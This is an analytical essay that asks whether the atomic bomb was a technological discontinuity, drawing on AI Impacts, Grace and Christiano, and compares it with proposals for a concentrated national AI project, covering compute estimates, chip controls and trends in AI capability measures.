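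Fat Man was 4,300 times as powerful by weight as TNT and about 2,400 times as powerful as hexanitrobenzene. The 2,400-fold increase is a little more than 11 doublings, which would have taken about 7,500 years at the old rate. The small difference from AI Impacts' figure comes from rounding and slightly different inputs.

The final step is to subtract the time that had passed since the previous record. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a discontinuity. The previous record, hexanitrobenzene, dates from 1942 in this data, so the calculation subtracts three years for a bomb in 1945 and would subtract 13 for a bomb in 1955.

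The table applies the same method to bombs that came later or were weaker. All of them have Fat Man's weight.

| First bomb | Energy per kilogram (TNT = 1) | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Fat Man in 1945 | 4,300 | 7,490 |
| The same bomb in 1955 | 4,300 | 7,480 |
| The same bomb in 2045 | 4,300 | 7,390 |
| Half as powerful, in 1945 | 2,150 | 6,820 |
| A tenth as powerful, in 1945 | 430 | 5,270 |
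| A hundredth as powerful, in 1945 | 43 | 3,050 |
| A thousandth as powerful, in 1945 | 4.3 | 840 |

Delaying the bomb by ten years reduces the jump by ten years, or about 0.13 percent. A delay of a century reduces it by only 1.3 percent. Halving the bomb's power reduces it much more, because that removes a whole doubling.

The figure of 7,000 years depends strongly on the line fitted to earlier progress. AI Impacts reports that a straight line, or a curve that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. With the numbers above, a straight line gives almost four million years. Earlier progress was so slow that dividing by its rate gives huge, unstable results. A safer claim is that the bomb was thousands of times as powerful as anything before it.

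The calculation doesn't favor either hypothesis, because the power of the later bomb is one of its inputs. It shows that a delay would hardly matter if the bomb stayed the same. Whether a program with less money would have built the same bomb depends on physics and engineering.

### Could a poorer program have started with a weaker bomb?

New technologies often start out only slightly better than the old ones. Grace gives the example of jet engines, which can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, although the first jet car to beat the piston cars did so by only a small margin. The first atomic bombs could likewise have wasted nearly all their energy and performed like good chemical explosives, and later ones could then have improved quickly. Grace thought critical mass ruled this out, though she was not sure how much weaker the first bombs could have been.

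A reader replied to her that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A chain reaction that starts too early can blow a bomb apart before it releases much energy. The reader also cited the Davy Crockett, a small American weapon of the 1960s that could explode with the force of only 10 tons of TNT. Another reader answered that the comparison should consider power relative to weight and whether a weaker weapon is easier to make. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still more than 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. It also took nearly two decades of further work to develop, so it is poor evidence that a beginner could have saved money by building a small weapon.

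North Korea is a better example for the hypothesis that investment set the size of the jump. Its first test, in October 2006, released less than a kiloton, although it came 61 years after the American one and the basic principles were public. If the device released half a kiloton and weighed as much as Fat Man, it released about 100 times as much energy as its weight in TNT. Had it been the world's first atomic bomb, it would still have been a jump of about 3,900 years by the method above. A poor program can evidently start with a weak bomb, but even this one would have been far more powerful for its weight than any chemical explosive.

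The Americans might have had a similar disappointment if they had not learned in time from the pilot pile at Oak Ridge that a plutonium gun would fail. A program that could not afford a pilot pile might have found out later, possibly from a failed test. Such a test would have been a visible step toward a full-strength bomb, but probably a short one, since the builders would already have had most of what they needed.

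The first two American designs also differed greatly in efficiency. About 1.3 percent of the uranium in Little Boy fissioned, compared with somewhat under 20 percent of the plutonium in Fat Man. Fat Man released about 14 times as much energy per kilogram of fissile material, but Little Boy carried ten times as much material, so per kilogram of total bomb weight Fat Man was only about a quarter more powerful. Little Boy's crude design required factories to produce more fissile material. A poor country that chose it would have waited longer for its first bomb, but that bomb would still have been thousands of times as powerful as its weight in TNT.

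In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that nobody can make a nuclear weapon much cheaper by accepting a weaker or less reliable one. This seems broadly right for a first bomb, because the builder has to pay for the plants before the bomb's strength matters. Cutting the budget of Los Alamos, which took only 4 percent of the American program's money, could have made the bomb worse but would have saved very little.

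A slow program would have shown no gain in explosive power until its first test, but it would have made gradual progress in other ways. Its reactors would have grown, and its stock of fissile material would have risen from milligrams to kilograms over several years. An observer who tracked those quantities would have expected the bomb.

Investment could therefore have changed the size of the jump, perhaps by a factor of ten and possibly more if the first test went badly, but the energy of fission explains most of it. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of earlier progress. A bomb of Fat Man's weight would have fallen below that threshold only if its yield was less than about 9.4 tons of TNT, roughly one two-thousandth of Fat Man's.

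### Did a high minimum cost produce the jump?

Grace noticed an awkward coincidence in this explanation. Explosives improved slowly for centuries, then the United States spent a fortune and they improved thousands of times over within a few years. If the size of the jump came from physics, it seems odd that the money and the jump arrived together. (She puts the spending at $19 billion, which is ten times too high, but her figure of about 1 percent of a year's GDP is roughly right.)

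A high minimum cost might connect the large investment to the large jump in explosive power. Suppose nobody can make any atomic bomb for less than several hundred million dollars. A government that spends a tenth of that gets no weapon, so explosives become no more powerful until someone pays the full price. Grace compares this to toothpaste that comes only in large buckets. A bucket may still be worth buying, but people would often choose a small tube if they could. If weak, cheap atomic bombs had been available, a government might have started with those and spent more later.

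In this account, physics caused the spending. Atomic bombs had to be both powerful and expensive, so any government that wanted one had to spend a lot at once. This minimum cost helps explain why there were no intermediate steps, but it cannot explain the size of the jump. If the same money had bought a chemical explosive twice as powerful as TNT, the jump would have equaled about 100 years of earlier progress instead of 7,000.

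Grace also saw a problem with the argument. The Americans tried to build a bomb almost as soon as they thought it was feasible. If price had been the main obstacle, governments might have known about the bomb for years before it became worth paying for. She suggested that the bomb may have been worth much more than its minimum cost, and that the United States paid extra to get it sooner. As evidence, she pointed to the several enrichment methods the Americans pursued at once and to the lower cost of other countries' later programs.

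The British figures support her. If a plutonium bomb cost $400 million to $500 million, the Americans spent about four times the minimum. The extra money improved the chance of having a bomb before the war ended and paid for a uranium bomb as well as a plutonium one. It did not make the explosion much bigger, since the two types were about equally powerful.

The war connects the spending and the date, because it made every useful weapon more valuable and delay more dangerous. Grace concludes that the one real coincidence left is that scientists discovered fission just before the largest war in history. She calls her conclusions speculative, but this one holds up well, because nothing about the approaching war explains why physicists understood fission when they did.

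### How much later without the war?

The answer depends on what else changes along with investment. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* describes a hypothetical world in which Hitler never comes to power in Germany. Jewish scientists do not have to flee, nobody fears a German bomb, and no government puts large sums into fission in 1939. Countries build research reactors over several years, then look for ways to generate cheap electricity, and military uses follow from the civilian ones. The article gives no date for a bomb in this world.

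Wellerstein does not give one either, but he thinks even the real wartime bomb was improbable. Roosevelt approved the program apparently without consulting anyone outside a small circle, and Wellerstein can easily imagine that a wider debate would have delayed or stopped it. He also notes that no country since has built its first bomb faster, and peace would have removed the main reason to hurry.

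Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) argues more confidently that someone would eventually have built the bomb. It says that the cost of a new advance falls exponentially with time, so that what was once impossible becomes inevitable, and that the Manhattan Project reached the bomb just as it became possible. The British program only weakly supports this, because most of its saving came from leaving out enrichment, and some must have come from what British scientists had learned in America.

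The later programs give a rough idea of the delay. They took between four and ten years from commitment to test, and the governments behind them all knew that a bomb would work. If research piles had started running in the 1940s and some government had decided around 1950 to make plutonium for a weapon, a first test in the second half of the 1950s would be plausible. The timing of that decision is the hardest part to estimate. In Britain, a few ministers decided to build a bomb at a single meeting in January 1947, with those in charge of spending absent, although the country could not afford the program. But those ministers knew about Hiroshima. Without that example, a government at peace might have put off the decision for many years.

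Peace would also have removed some obstacles. The war ended the early French work on piles, interrupted Soviet research, and led physicists in several countries to stop publishing. With open journals and no invasions, scientists might have worked out the physics sooner. If Hitler had come to power but war had not broken out, fear of Germany could still have produced a military program, perhaps only a few years later. Popp and colleagues think Germany would have needed a major program by about mid-1940 to build even a few plutonium bombs.

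Any such date needs a wide margin of error, because people who knew far more about their own case got it badly wrong. A participant in the discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* recalls that some American planners expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four.

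## Do few competitors and concentrated investment predict technological jumps?

The atomic bomb was an enormous jump in explosive power, and it came from one very large project with hardly any competitors. Some people who study technology think these facts are connected. When many groups compete, somebody takes each small step as soon as it is worthwhile, so progress looks smooth. A group can skip the small steps if it has few competitors or suddenly spends far more than anyone before it. If this is right, someone could predict jumps just by counting competitors and tracking spending.

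### The case for smooth progress

The argument has several premises:

1. A poor version of a new device is usually possible, and easier to build than a good one.
2. Even the poor version is worth something, so somebody gains by building it.
3. The more a device would be worth, the more people try to build it.
4. In a crowded field, somebody therefore builds the poor version early, and others improve it a little at a time.
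5. In an empty field, or one that a single rich newcomer enters, nobody may build the early versions, and the first one to appear may be far better than whatever it replaces.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, puts a similar idea in terms of price. In this model, many possible projects all get a little cheaper every year. A project that is a great bargain this year was already a good deal last year, so somebody would have done it then. The model therefore allows a new technology to suddenly be very powerful only if it is also very expensive.

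The AI researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that technology improves smoothly. He thinks valuable things usually take a lot of work, and that larger rewards attract more people to do it. He accepts that progress can jump in small fields. Few people were trying to build airplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but their airplane needed years of improvement before it mattered much.

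Christiano doesn't think it was an accident that the bomb came from the United States, which he estimates accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. But *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. He treats the bomb as an extreme case and calls the argument for a jump much stronger for it than for any other technology. Energy per kilogram matters much less in a power station than in war, and he notes that nuclear power, which exploits the same gap, doesn't seem to have been a major jump.

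In 2021 Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated whether AI would advance smoothly, and they often discussed older inventions. Yudkowsky argued that a device with 95 percent of the right technology need not have a large part of the effect. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago was almost the same an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, but it produced hardly any power then. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 times it grows about 22,000-fold.

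A pile that goes from inert to reactive when someone adds a little material is a good example of a tiny change with a huge effect, but AI Impacts points out that this effect is unrelated to the jump in explosive power. A chain reaction would also start suddenly in a material that held no more energy than TNT, and a bomb made from that material would be an ordinary one.

Two other participants disagreed about how much history helps in predicting such jumps. Rob Bensinger argued that someone in 1800 guessing the power of a future superbomb should have thought about physics, because the history of ships and buildings would tell them almost nothing. Rohin Shah replied that a person who knows no details should start from how often big jumps happen, then revise the estimate on learning that the bomb relies on new physics. For the bomb, both approaches would have led to much the same estimate. By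 the spring of 1940, Frisch and Peierls could estimate the explosion from the physics, and no record of past inventions would have improved their answer.

The smooth view also depends on how one defines a field. In 1939, a big jump looked unlikely if the field was explosives, which was crowded after centuries of work by chemists, but possible if it was nuclear fission, which was a few months old and had almost no competitors. Anyone predicting jumps from the number of competitors has to choose a definition before knowing the result.

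### What AI Impacts counted

The largest collection of evidence is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020. The researchers collected possible jumps by thinking of examples, searching online and asking other people. Discover Magazine reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples.

For each candidate, the researchers chose something to measure, such as the weight of the largest ship, and calculated jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, as they did for the bomb. Suppose the last record was 600, set five years ago, and records had been rising by two a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers classed a jump as large if it was at least 100 years, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

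They examined 38 trends, and 12 of them, or 32 percent, had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused these jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the atomic bomb
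- the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

Grace (2020) looked for common features of such cases in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Jumps often came with a lasting change in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Four of the ten events involved speed across the Atlantic.

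Grace lists four features of the bomb that might explain its jump: a new source of energy, a massive investment, the late discovery that it was possible, and the need for a critical mass. One case is not enough to separate their effects. She leaves open whether jumps are rarer when people work harder and more directly on the thing being measured. This question is close to the one about competitors, but she did not compare the trends by budget or by number of rivals.

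Its closest evidence comes from comparing trends in a single good feature of a product, such as a ship's size, with trends in how well the product does its main job, which buyers presumably care about more.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
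| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother where more people want it. But the third row has only six trends, and its count of zero apparently excludes two cotton gins from the 1700s. Each looks like a jump of more than a thousand years of progress, though the records are so poor that gradual improvements may be missing from them.

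AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its 32 percent as a rough upper limit for technology in general. This selection also makes the list a poor test of whether concentrated investment predicts jumps, because it leaves out most of the expensive projects that led to ordinary progress. A proper test would start with a list of large, concentrated projects, including the forgotten ones, and then check how many produced a jump.

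### Concentrated and dispersed efforts

A few well-known cases can still show whether the claim has obvious exceptions. The table sorts them by whether one project dominated the effort and whether AI Impacts found a jump of at least 100 years.

| | Large jump | No large jump found |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant project | Atomic bomb; V-2; *Great Eastern* | B-29; Apollo |
| Several groups | Ceramic superconductors; first nonstop Atlantic flight | Telecommunications capacity; chess programs |

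After the bomb, the V-2 rocket is the best support for the claim. Germany spent about 2 billion marks on it, and in 1942 it reached an altitude of 85 kilometers, twice the height reached by the Paris Gun's shells. AI Impacts counts that as a jump equal to 120 years of progress at the previous rate. But the gun's record was already 24 years old, and Grace does not include the V-2 among the ten robust cases. The V-2 was also meant to hit distant cities, so its altitude was a by-product.

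The B-29 bomber cost more than the atomic bomb, but it isn't among the jumps AI Impacts found in airspeed, altitude or speed across the Atlantic. The only jump of more than ten years in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 was made by a British jet in 1956. The B-29's absence is weak evidence against the claim, because the Army wanted the bomber to carry heavy loads over long distances, which AI Impacts did not measure. The B-29 also had many competitors despite its concentrated funding, since the Army was paying for one design in an industry full of aircraft makers.

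Apollo took the same share of American GDP in its peak year as the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't appear among the altitude jumps either, because a rocket had already sent small pellets 864,000 kilometers from Earth in 1957, more than twice as far as the Moon. Landing people on the Moon was completely new, so there was no earlier trend to compare it with.

The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts has no complete record for all ships, so it compares the *Great Eastern* with British warships. Assuming ships were growing by a steady percentage, it finds a jump equal to about 400 years of earlier growth. The warships' growth was actually accelerating, and extending that trend reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years.

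The *Great Eastern* was built when there were many shipbuilders, so a lack of competitors does not explain its size. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted a giant ship for the route to the Far East, which never had enough traffic to fill one. The ship lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a bigger one for about four decades. Builders who needed a profit had good reason to increase the size of their ships more gradually.

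Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are the clearest exception to the claim. In 1986 a small team found a ceramic that worked at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the limit theory was thought to allow. This jump equaled 26 years of progress at the previous rate. The discovery set off a rush of work on similar materials, and the next year another ceramic worked at over 90 degrees, a jump of 140 years. The larger jump therefore came as the field was filling up. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and it now rose by 5.7.

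Several teams also competed to make the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, for a large prize offered by the *Daily Mail* newspaper. John Alcock and Arthur Brown won in a modified bomber, crossing about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Airplanes had been improving gradually for 16 years, but none could set a transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first airplane was already as fast as the record liner of 1909. By the time airplanes could cross the Atlantic, they were much faster than ships.

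The intercontinental missile followed a similar pattern. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to start at about 7,000 knots, so the first one to make the trip had to be much faster than any airplane of the time. The Soviet Union tested one successfully in August 1957 and the United States first launched its own that year, but competition between them did not produce an earlier, slower missile that could cross the ocean.

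These cases are too few and too carefully chosen for percentages to be meaningful, but they show that a single dominant project is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jump. The number of builders probably matters most where intermediate versions are possible. Somebody could have built a ship twice as heavy as the previous record holder, and enough demand would have encouraged it. But an airplane that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic could not have won the race to cross it, however many teams competed.

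### Was the bomb a neglected opportunity?

Grace argues that the bomb does not fit the situation the claim would explain best, in which smaller steps had been available for years and too few people had been looking for them. A few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally thought such weapons were impossible. She writes that nobody had considered and then rejected investing in nuclear weapons, and that governments thought the bomb deserved a significant share of GDP as soon as they considered it seriously.

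She is right about the years before 1939 but goes too far about the years after. Governments did neglect the bomb, but for a few years rather than decades. The German Army considered the bomb and withdrew in early 1942. The Japanese Navy's committee concluded that nobody could finish one during the war. The United States took more than two years to go from its first small grants to approving plants.

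### Explosive power per dollar

Christiano's view is about progress that people are willing to pay for, and an air force does not buy energy per kilogram for its own sake. If the bomb gave no more explosive power per dollar than TNT, his view that progress is smooth would still hold for power per dollar, which matters more to a buyer.

Grace estimates that one early bomb cost about $25 million to make once the plants existed. TNT with the same energy would have cost about $21 million. (She gives the bomb's yield as 200 kilotons, but the TNT price only fits a yield of 20 kilotons.) AI Impacts makes a fuller comparison, in 2014 dollars, in its study of explosives.

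| Explosive | Cost of the energy in a ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| The nine bombs built by 1946, with all development costs | $111,000 |
| 3,000 American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

Early atomic bombs cost somewhat more than TNT for the same energy if development is excluded, and about ten times as much if it is included. The cost appears to have later fallen about 40-fold (last row), though some of the weapons in that row may have been refurbished old ones.

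The evidence is thin. The $25 million figure comes from a story about the Nagasaki mission, in which an admiral asked the pilot just before take-off what the bomb had cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. The TNT price comes from a congressional hearing around the end of the First World War, and it covers only the explosive, whereas the atomic bomb's price covers the whole weapon. AI Impacts found no long series of earlier prices, so it could not measure whether there was a jump. It is still reasonable to conclude that the first atomic bombs were not dramatically cheaper sources of explosive energy.

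Including delivery changes the comparison. A B-29 could carry about 9 tons of bombs, so dropping 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken more than 2,000 flights, while a single B-29 could carry an atomic bomb with the same energy. Grace notes that aircraft and crews appear to have cost much more than the bombs they dropped, so the cost of using explosives may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of making them. However, a single huge explosion wastes much of its energy on places that smaller bombs would have destroyed.

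Christiano tried to capture this in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* by comparing the cost per person killed. He put ordinary firebombing at £5,000 per death, which he guessed was about $10,000, and assumed that each atomic bomb killed 100,000 people. Dividing the Manhattan Project's $1.83 billion between the two bombs dropped on Japan gives about $9,000 per death. At the wartime exchange rate, £5,000 was worth $20,000, so the bombs may have been cheaper relative to firebombing than he thought. He estimated that by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, they were about ten times as cost-effective as firebombing.

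He tentatively concluded that it took about four years to build the bomb and another four for it to pull well ahead of conventional explosives, and he asked readers to correct these figures. Even in his version, progress was not very smooth. He says the economy was doubling every 20 years, and at that rate a tenfold improvement would take about 66 years.

Competition also does not easily explain why the first bombs brought no jump in explosive power per dollar. Their cost depended on how difficult it was to enrich uranium and make plutonium. If enrichment had turned out to be 20 times easier, the first bombs could have brought such a jump with the same number of competitors.

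### What the energy gap explains

If ten countries had started modest bomb programs in 1939 and shared their results, they might have built a working pile sooner, and perhaps a bomb too. But they could not have built a nuclear explosive three times as powerful as TNT, then one ten times as powerful, because any device that worked at all would almost certainly have been far more powerful than either. The energy gap between nuclear and chemical explosives, rather than the number of competitors, explains why there were no such intermediate steps.

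Physics may also help explain why so few countries competed, because it set a high minimum cost for a bomb, which kept most countries out. If so, few competitors and a large jump would occur together without one causing the other.

The number of competitors does explain why the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years. Christiano thought a lead that long was enough for a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union. Some of his readers disagreed, because the United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948 and would have had to deliver them in slow aircraft that jet fighters could shoot down.

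Large improvements continued after the war, even with more competitors. AI Impacts puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight, and the best of 1960 at 5 million times. This 1,100-fold gain took 15 years, during an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Much of it came from hydrogen bombs, which used a second new source of energy, the joining of light nuclei.

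## What the comparison implies for concentrated AI projects, as of December 2026

Since 2024, American officials and writers have argued about whether the government should develop AI as it developed the atomic bomb, with one organization holding most of the money, staff and equipment. The bomb's history suggests that such a project would affect when a technology arrives and who has it first more than how powerful it is. This applies to AI only if it resembles the bomb in the ways that mattered.

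### Who has proposed an AI Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected US officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual job. He predicted that a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built in record time.

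In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a program of this kind its top recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for deeper government involvement on security grounds. It contends that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company.

In its Genesis Mission order of November 2025, the Trump administration told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data for AI research, and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The administration has not merged any companies. In October 2026 the president named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). General Groves, by contrast, could take machinists from companies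 that didn't want to give them up.

Maxwell Tabarrok replied to Aschenbrenner in *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* (2024). He argued that no government ever ran a Manhattan Project for electricity, even though every tank and missile depends on it. Governments buy most military technology from an open industry and keep only the last few production steps secret. He thought AI would be similar, because a model becomes a weapon only when someone adds tools, data and secret knowledge of the task. He conceded that governments would fight for exclusive control if AGI turned out to be a single system that could do anything on command.

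Others object to the comparison itself. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American project would provoke China and invite sabotage. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Some support public ownership for quite different reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies because he considers their owners dangerous.

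### How large a project could be

Berg and Ho (2025) made the most detailed estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* They measured a project's size by the number of arithmetic operations in its largest training run, the long computation that produces a model. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' computers and spend a share of GDP comparable to the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's.

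Berg and Ho estimated in two ways how large a run a concentrated AI project could carry out by the end of 2027. The first estimate was based on past spending. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, and NASA's peak share during Apollo about $244 billion. Three years at NASA's level would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second was based on the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway. Pooled, these would equal about 27 million Nvidia H100s and allow a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹.

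| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ |
| Grok 3, the largest run known in mid-2025 | about 4 × 10²⁶ |
| National project at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP | about 6 × 10²⁸ |
| National project at NASA's Apollo-era share | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| All the chips that American companies were likely to buy | about 3 × 10²⁹ |

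The fourth row applies their formula to half the money. Their headline figure is therefore for a project more like an Apollo program, or a merger of the whole industry, than one with the Manhattan Project's share of the economy.

The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use. They thought the government could supply it by giving the project priority access to power from new gas-fired plants. They also listed reasons for doubt: a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, heavy demand would raise prices, and developers usually need time for smaller trial runs before a big one.

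Their most useful result for comparison with the bomb is that merging alone, without any extra money, would give the largest American project four to five times as much computing power. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this would bring the next few years' models forward by about a year.

The estimate is much less informative about what the models could do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than Grok 3 had used more than a year earlier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited better algorithms with much of the recent growth in capabilities but still called computing power an important foundation for AI research. A project 2,000 times as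 large as those Claude runs would probably build a better model, but nobody can tell from the number of operations how much better.

### The two industries compared

The AI industry of 2026 already takes a larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project did, but no single organization controls it.

| | Atomic bomb, 1944 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | One, the United States with Britain | At least three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
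| Nearest foreign rival | Soviet Union, with about 100 people in its main laboratory | Chinese developers, whose open-weight models trail by some months |
| Share of US GDP | A little over 0.4% | About 1.6% |
| Largest project's share of the national effort | Nearly all | Perhaps a fifth to a quarter |
| Value of a half-finished product | None | Customers pay for it |
| Scarce material | Uranium ore | Advanced chips |

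(An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file of numbers that makes it work, so anyone with enough chips can run it.)

The 1.6 percent comes from *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, an investor's tally that puts spending on AI infrastructure at $500 billion. It is a rough figure. The tally dates it to 2024, but the percentage implies a GDP of about $31 trillion, which fits 2025 better.

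The fifth row follows from Berg and Ho's claim about pooling. If a merger would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five, that project has 20 to 25 percent of the total. A fifth to a quarter of 1.6 percent of GDP is 0.3 to 0.4 percent. On these rough numbers, the biggest AI company may already be about as large relative to its economy as the Manhattan Project was in 1944, with several others of similar size.

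### Chips and ore

By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, according to Ord's figures, but this did not hold up the Soviet bomb program for long. Advanced chips look like a similar chokepoint, and the United States already restricts their sale to China. But control over chips is stronger than control over ore in some respects and weaker in others.

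Control over advanced chips should last longer than control over uranium ore did. The Soviets found new uranium once they looked hard enough, but a country that cannot buy advanced chips has to build factories that very few companies know how to run. In this respect, chips are more like the enriched uranium from Oak Ridge than like the ore from the Congo.

Unlike a stock of uranium, however, a stock of chips loses its value. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. At that rate, the same money would buy nearly 14 times as much computing ten years later. Groves could hope to exhaust the Congo mine and leave nothing for anyone else, but a government that bought every chip in 2026 would have to keep buying.

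Better algorithms also reduce the computing a rival needs. According to IT之家's account of McCandlish's remarks, Anthropic had once called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, because strong models were falling below the old one. If regulators who count operations could miss Anthropic's best models, export controls that count chips could miss a rival's.

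The side that has the chips has a weakness too, in its supply lines. A war over Taiwan would threaten American chip supplies much as submarines threatened the ships carrying uranium ore from the Congo.

### Does AI have a critical mass?

People who compare AI with the bomb are often thinking of how suddenly a chain reaction starts. Similarly, AI might improve slowly until it is good enough at AI research to improve itself, and then improve much faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

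AI Impacts argued in 2015 that critical mass explains little of the jump in explosive power. The first explosion came less than seven years after physicists learned that concentrated uranium mattered. Even if bombs had improved smoothly over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The group found no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

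The record since then mostly supports this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026. Developers released many models in between, whereas nobody built an explosive ten or a hundred times as powerful as TNT on the way to the bomb.

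AI's effects could still be sudden. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 2,400-fold in about three years and four months, from 27 hours to more than 30 years of full-time work. Explosive power by weight grew by the same factor with Fat Man. The method AI Impacts used for explosives would not count the growth in time horizons as a jump, because it would only continue an already fast trend.

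Time horizons are an imperfect ruler for such a calculation:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that equal multiples are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
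- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecasts are 33 and 41 times too long.
- Models are weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

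Naam's objection is the most serious one for predicting AI's effects. It matters less for the question of sudden jumps, because slower progress on messy work is even weaker evidence of one.

#### A sharp break in one measure

One measure, pretraining loss, did change abruptly in 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. At the old rate, nine months of the recent decline would have taken about five years.

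There are at least two unexciting explanations. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once (gw 2026, *gw's Shortform*).

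If gw is right, the break happened because improvements piled up unused and one organization released them together, not because of any gap in nature. A single national project could produce the same kind of jump by getting stuck on a problem for two years, since nobody else would be moving ahead in the meantime.

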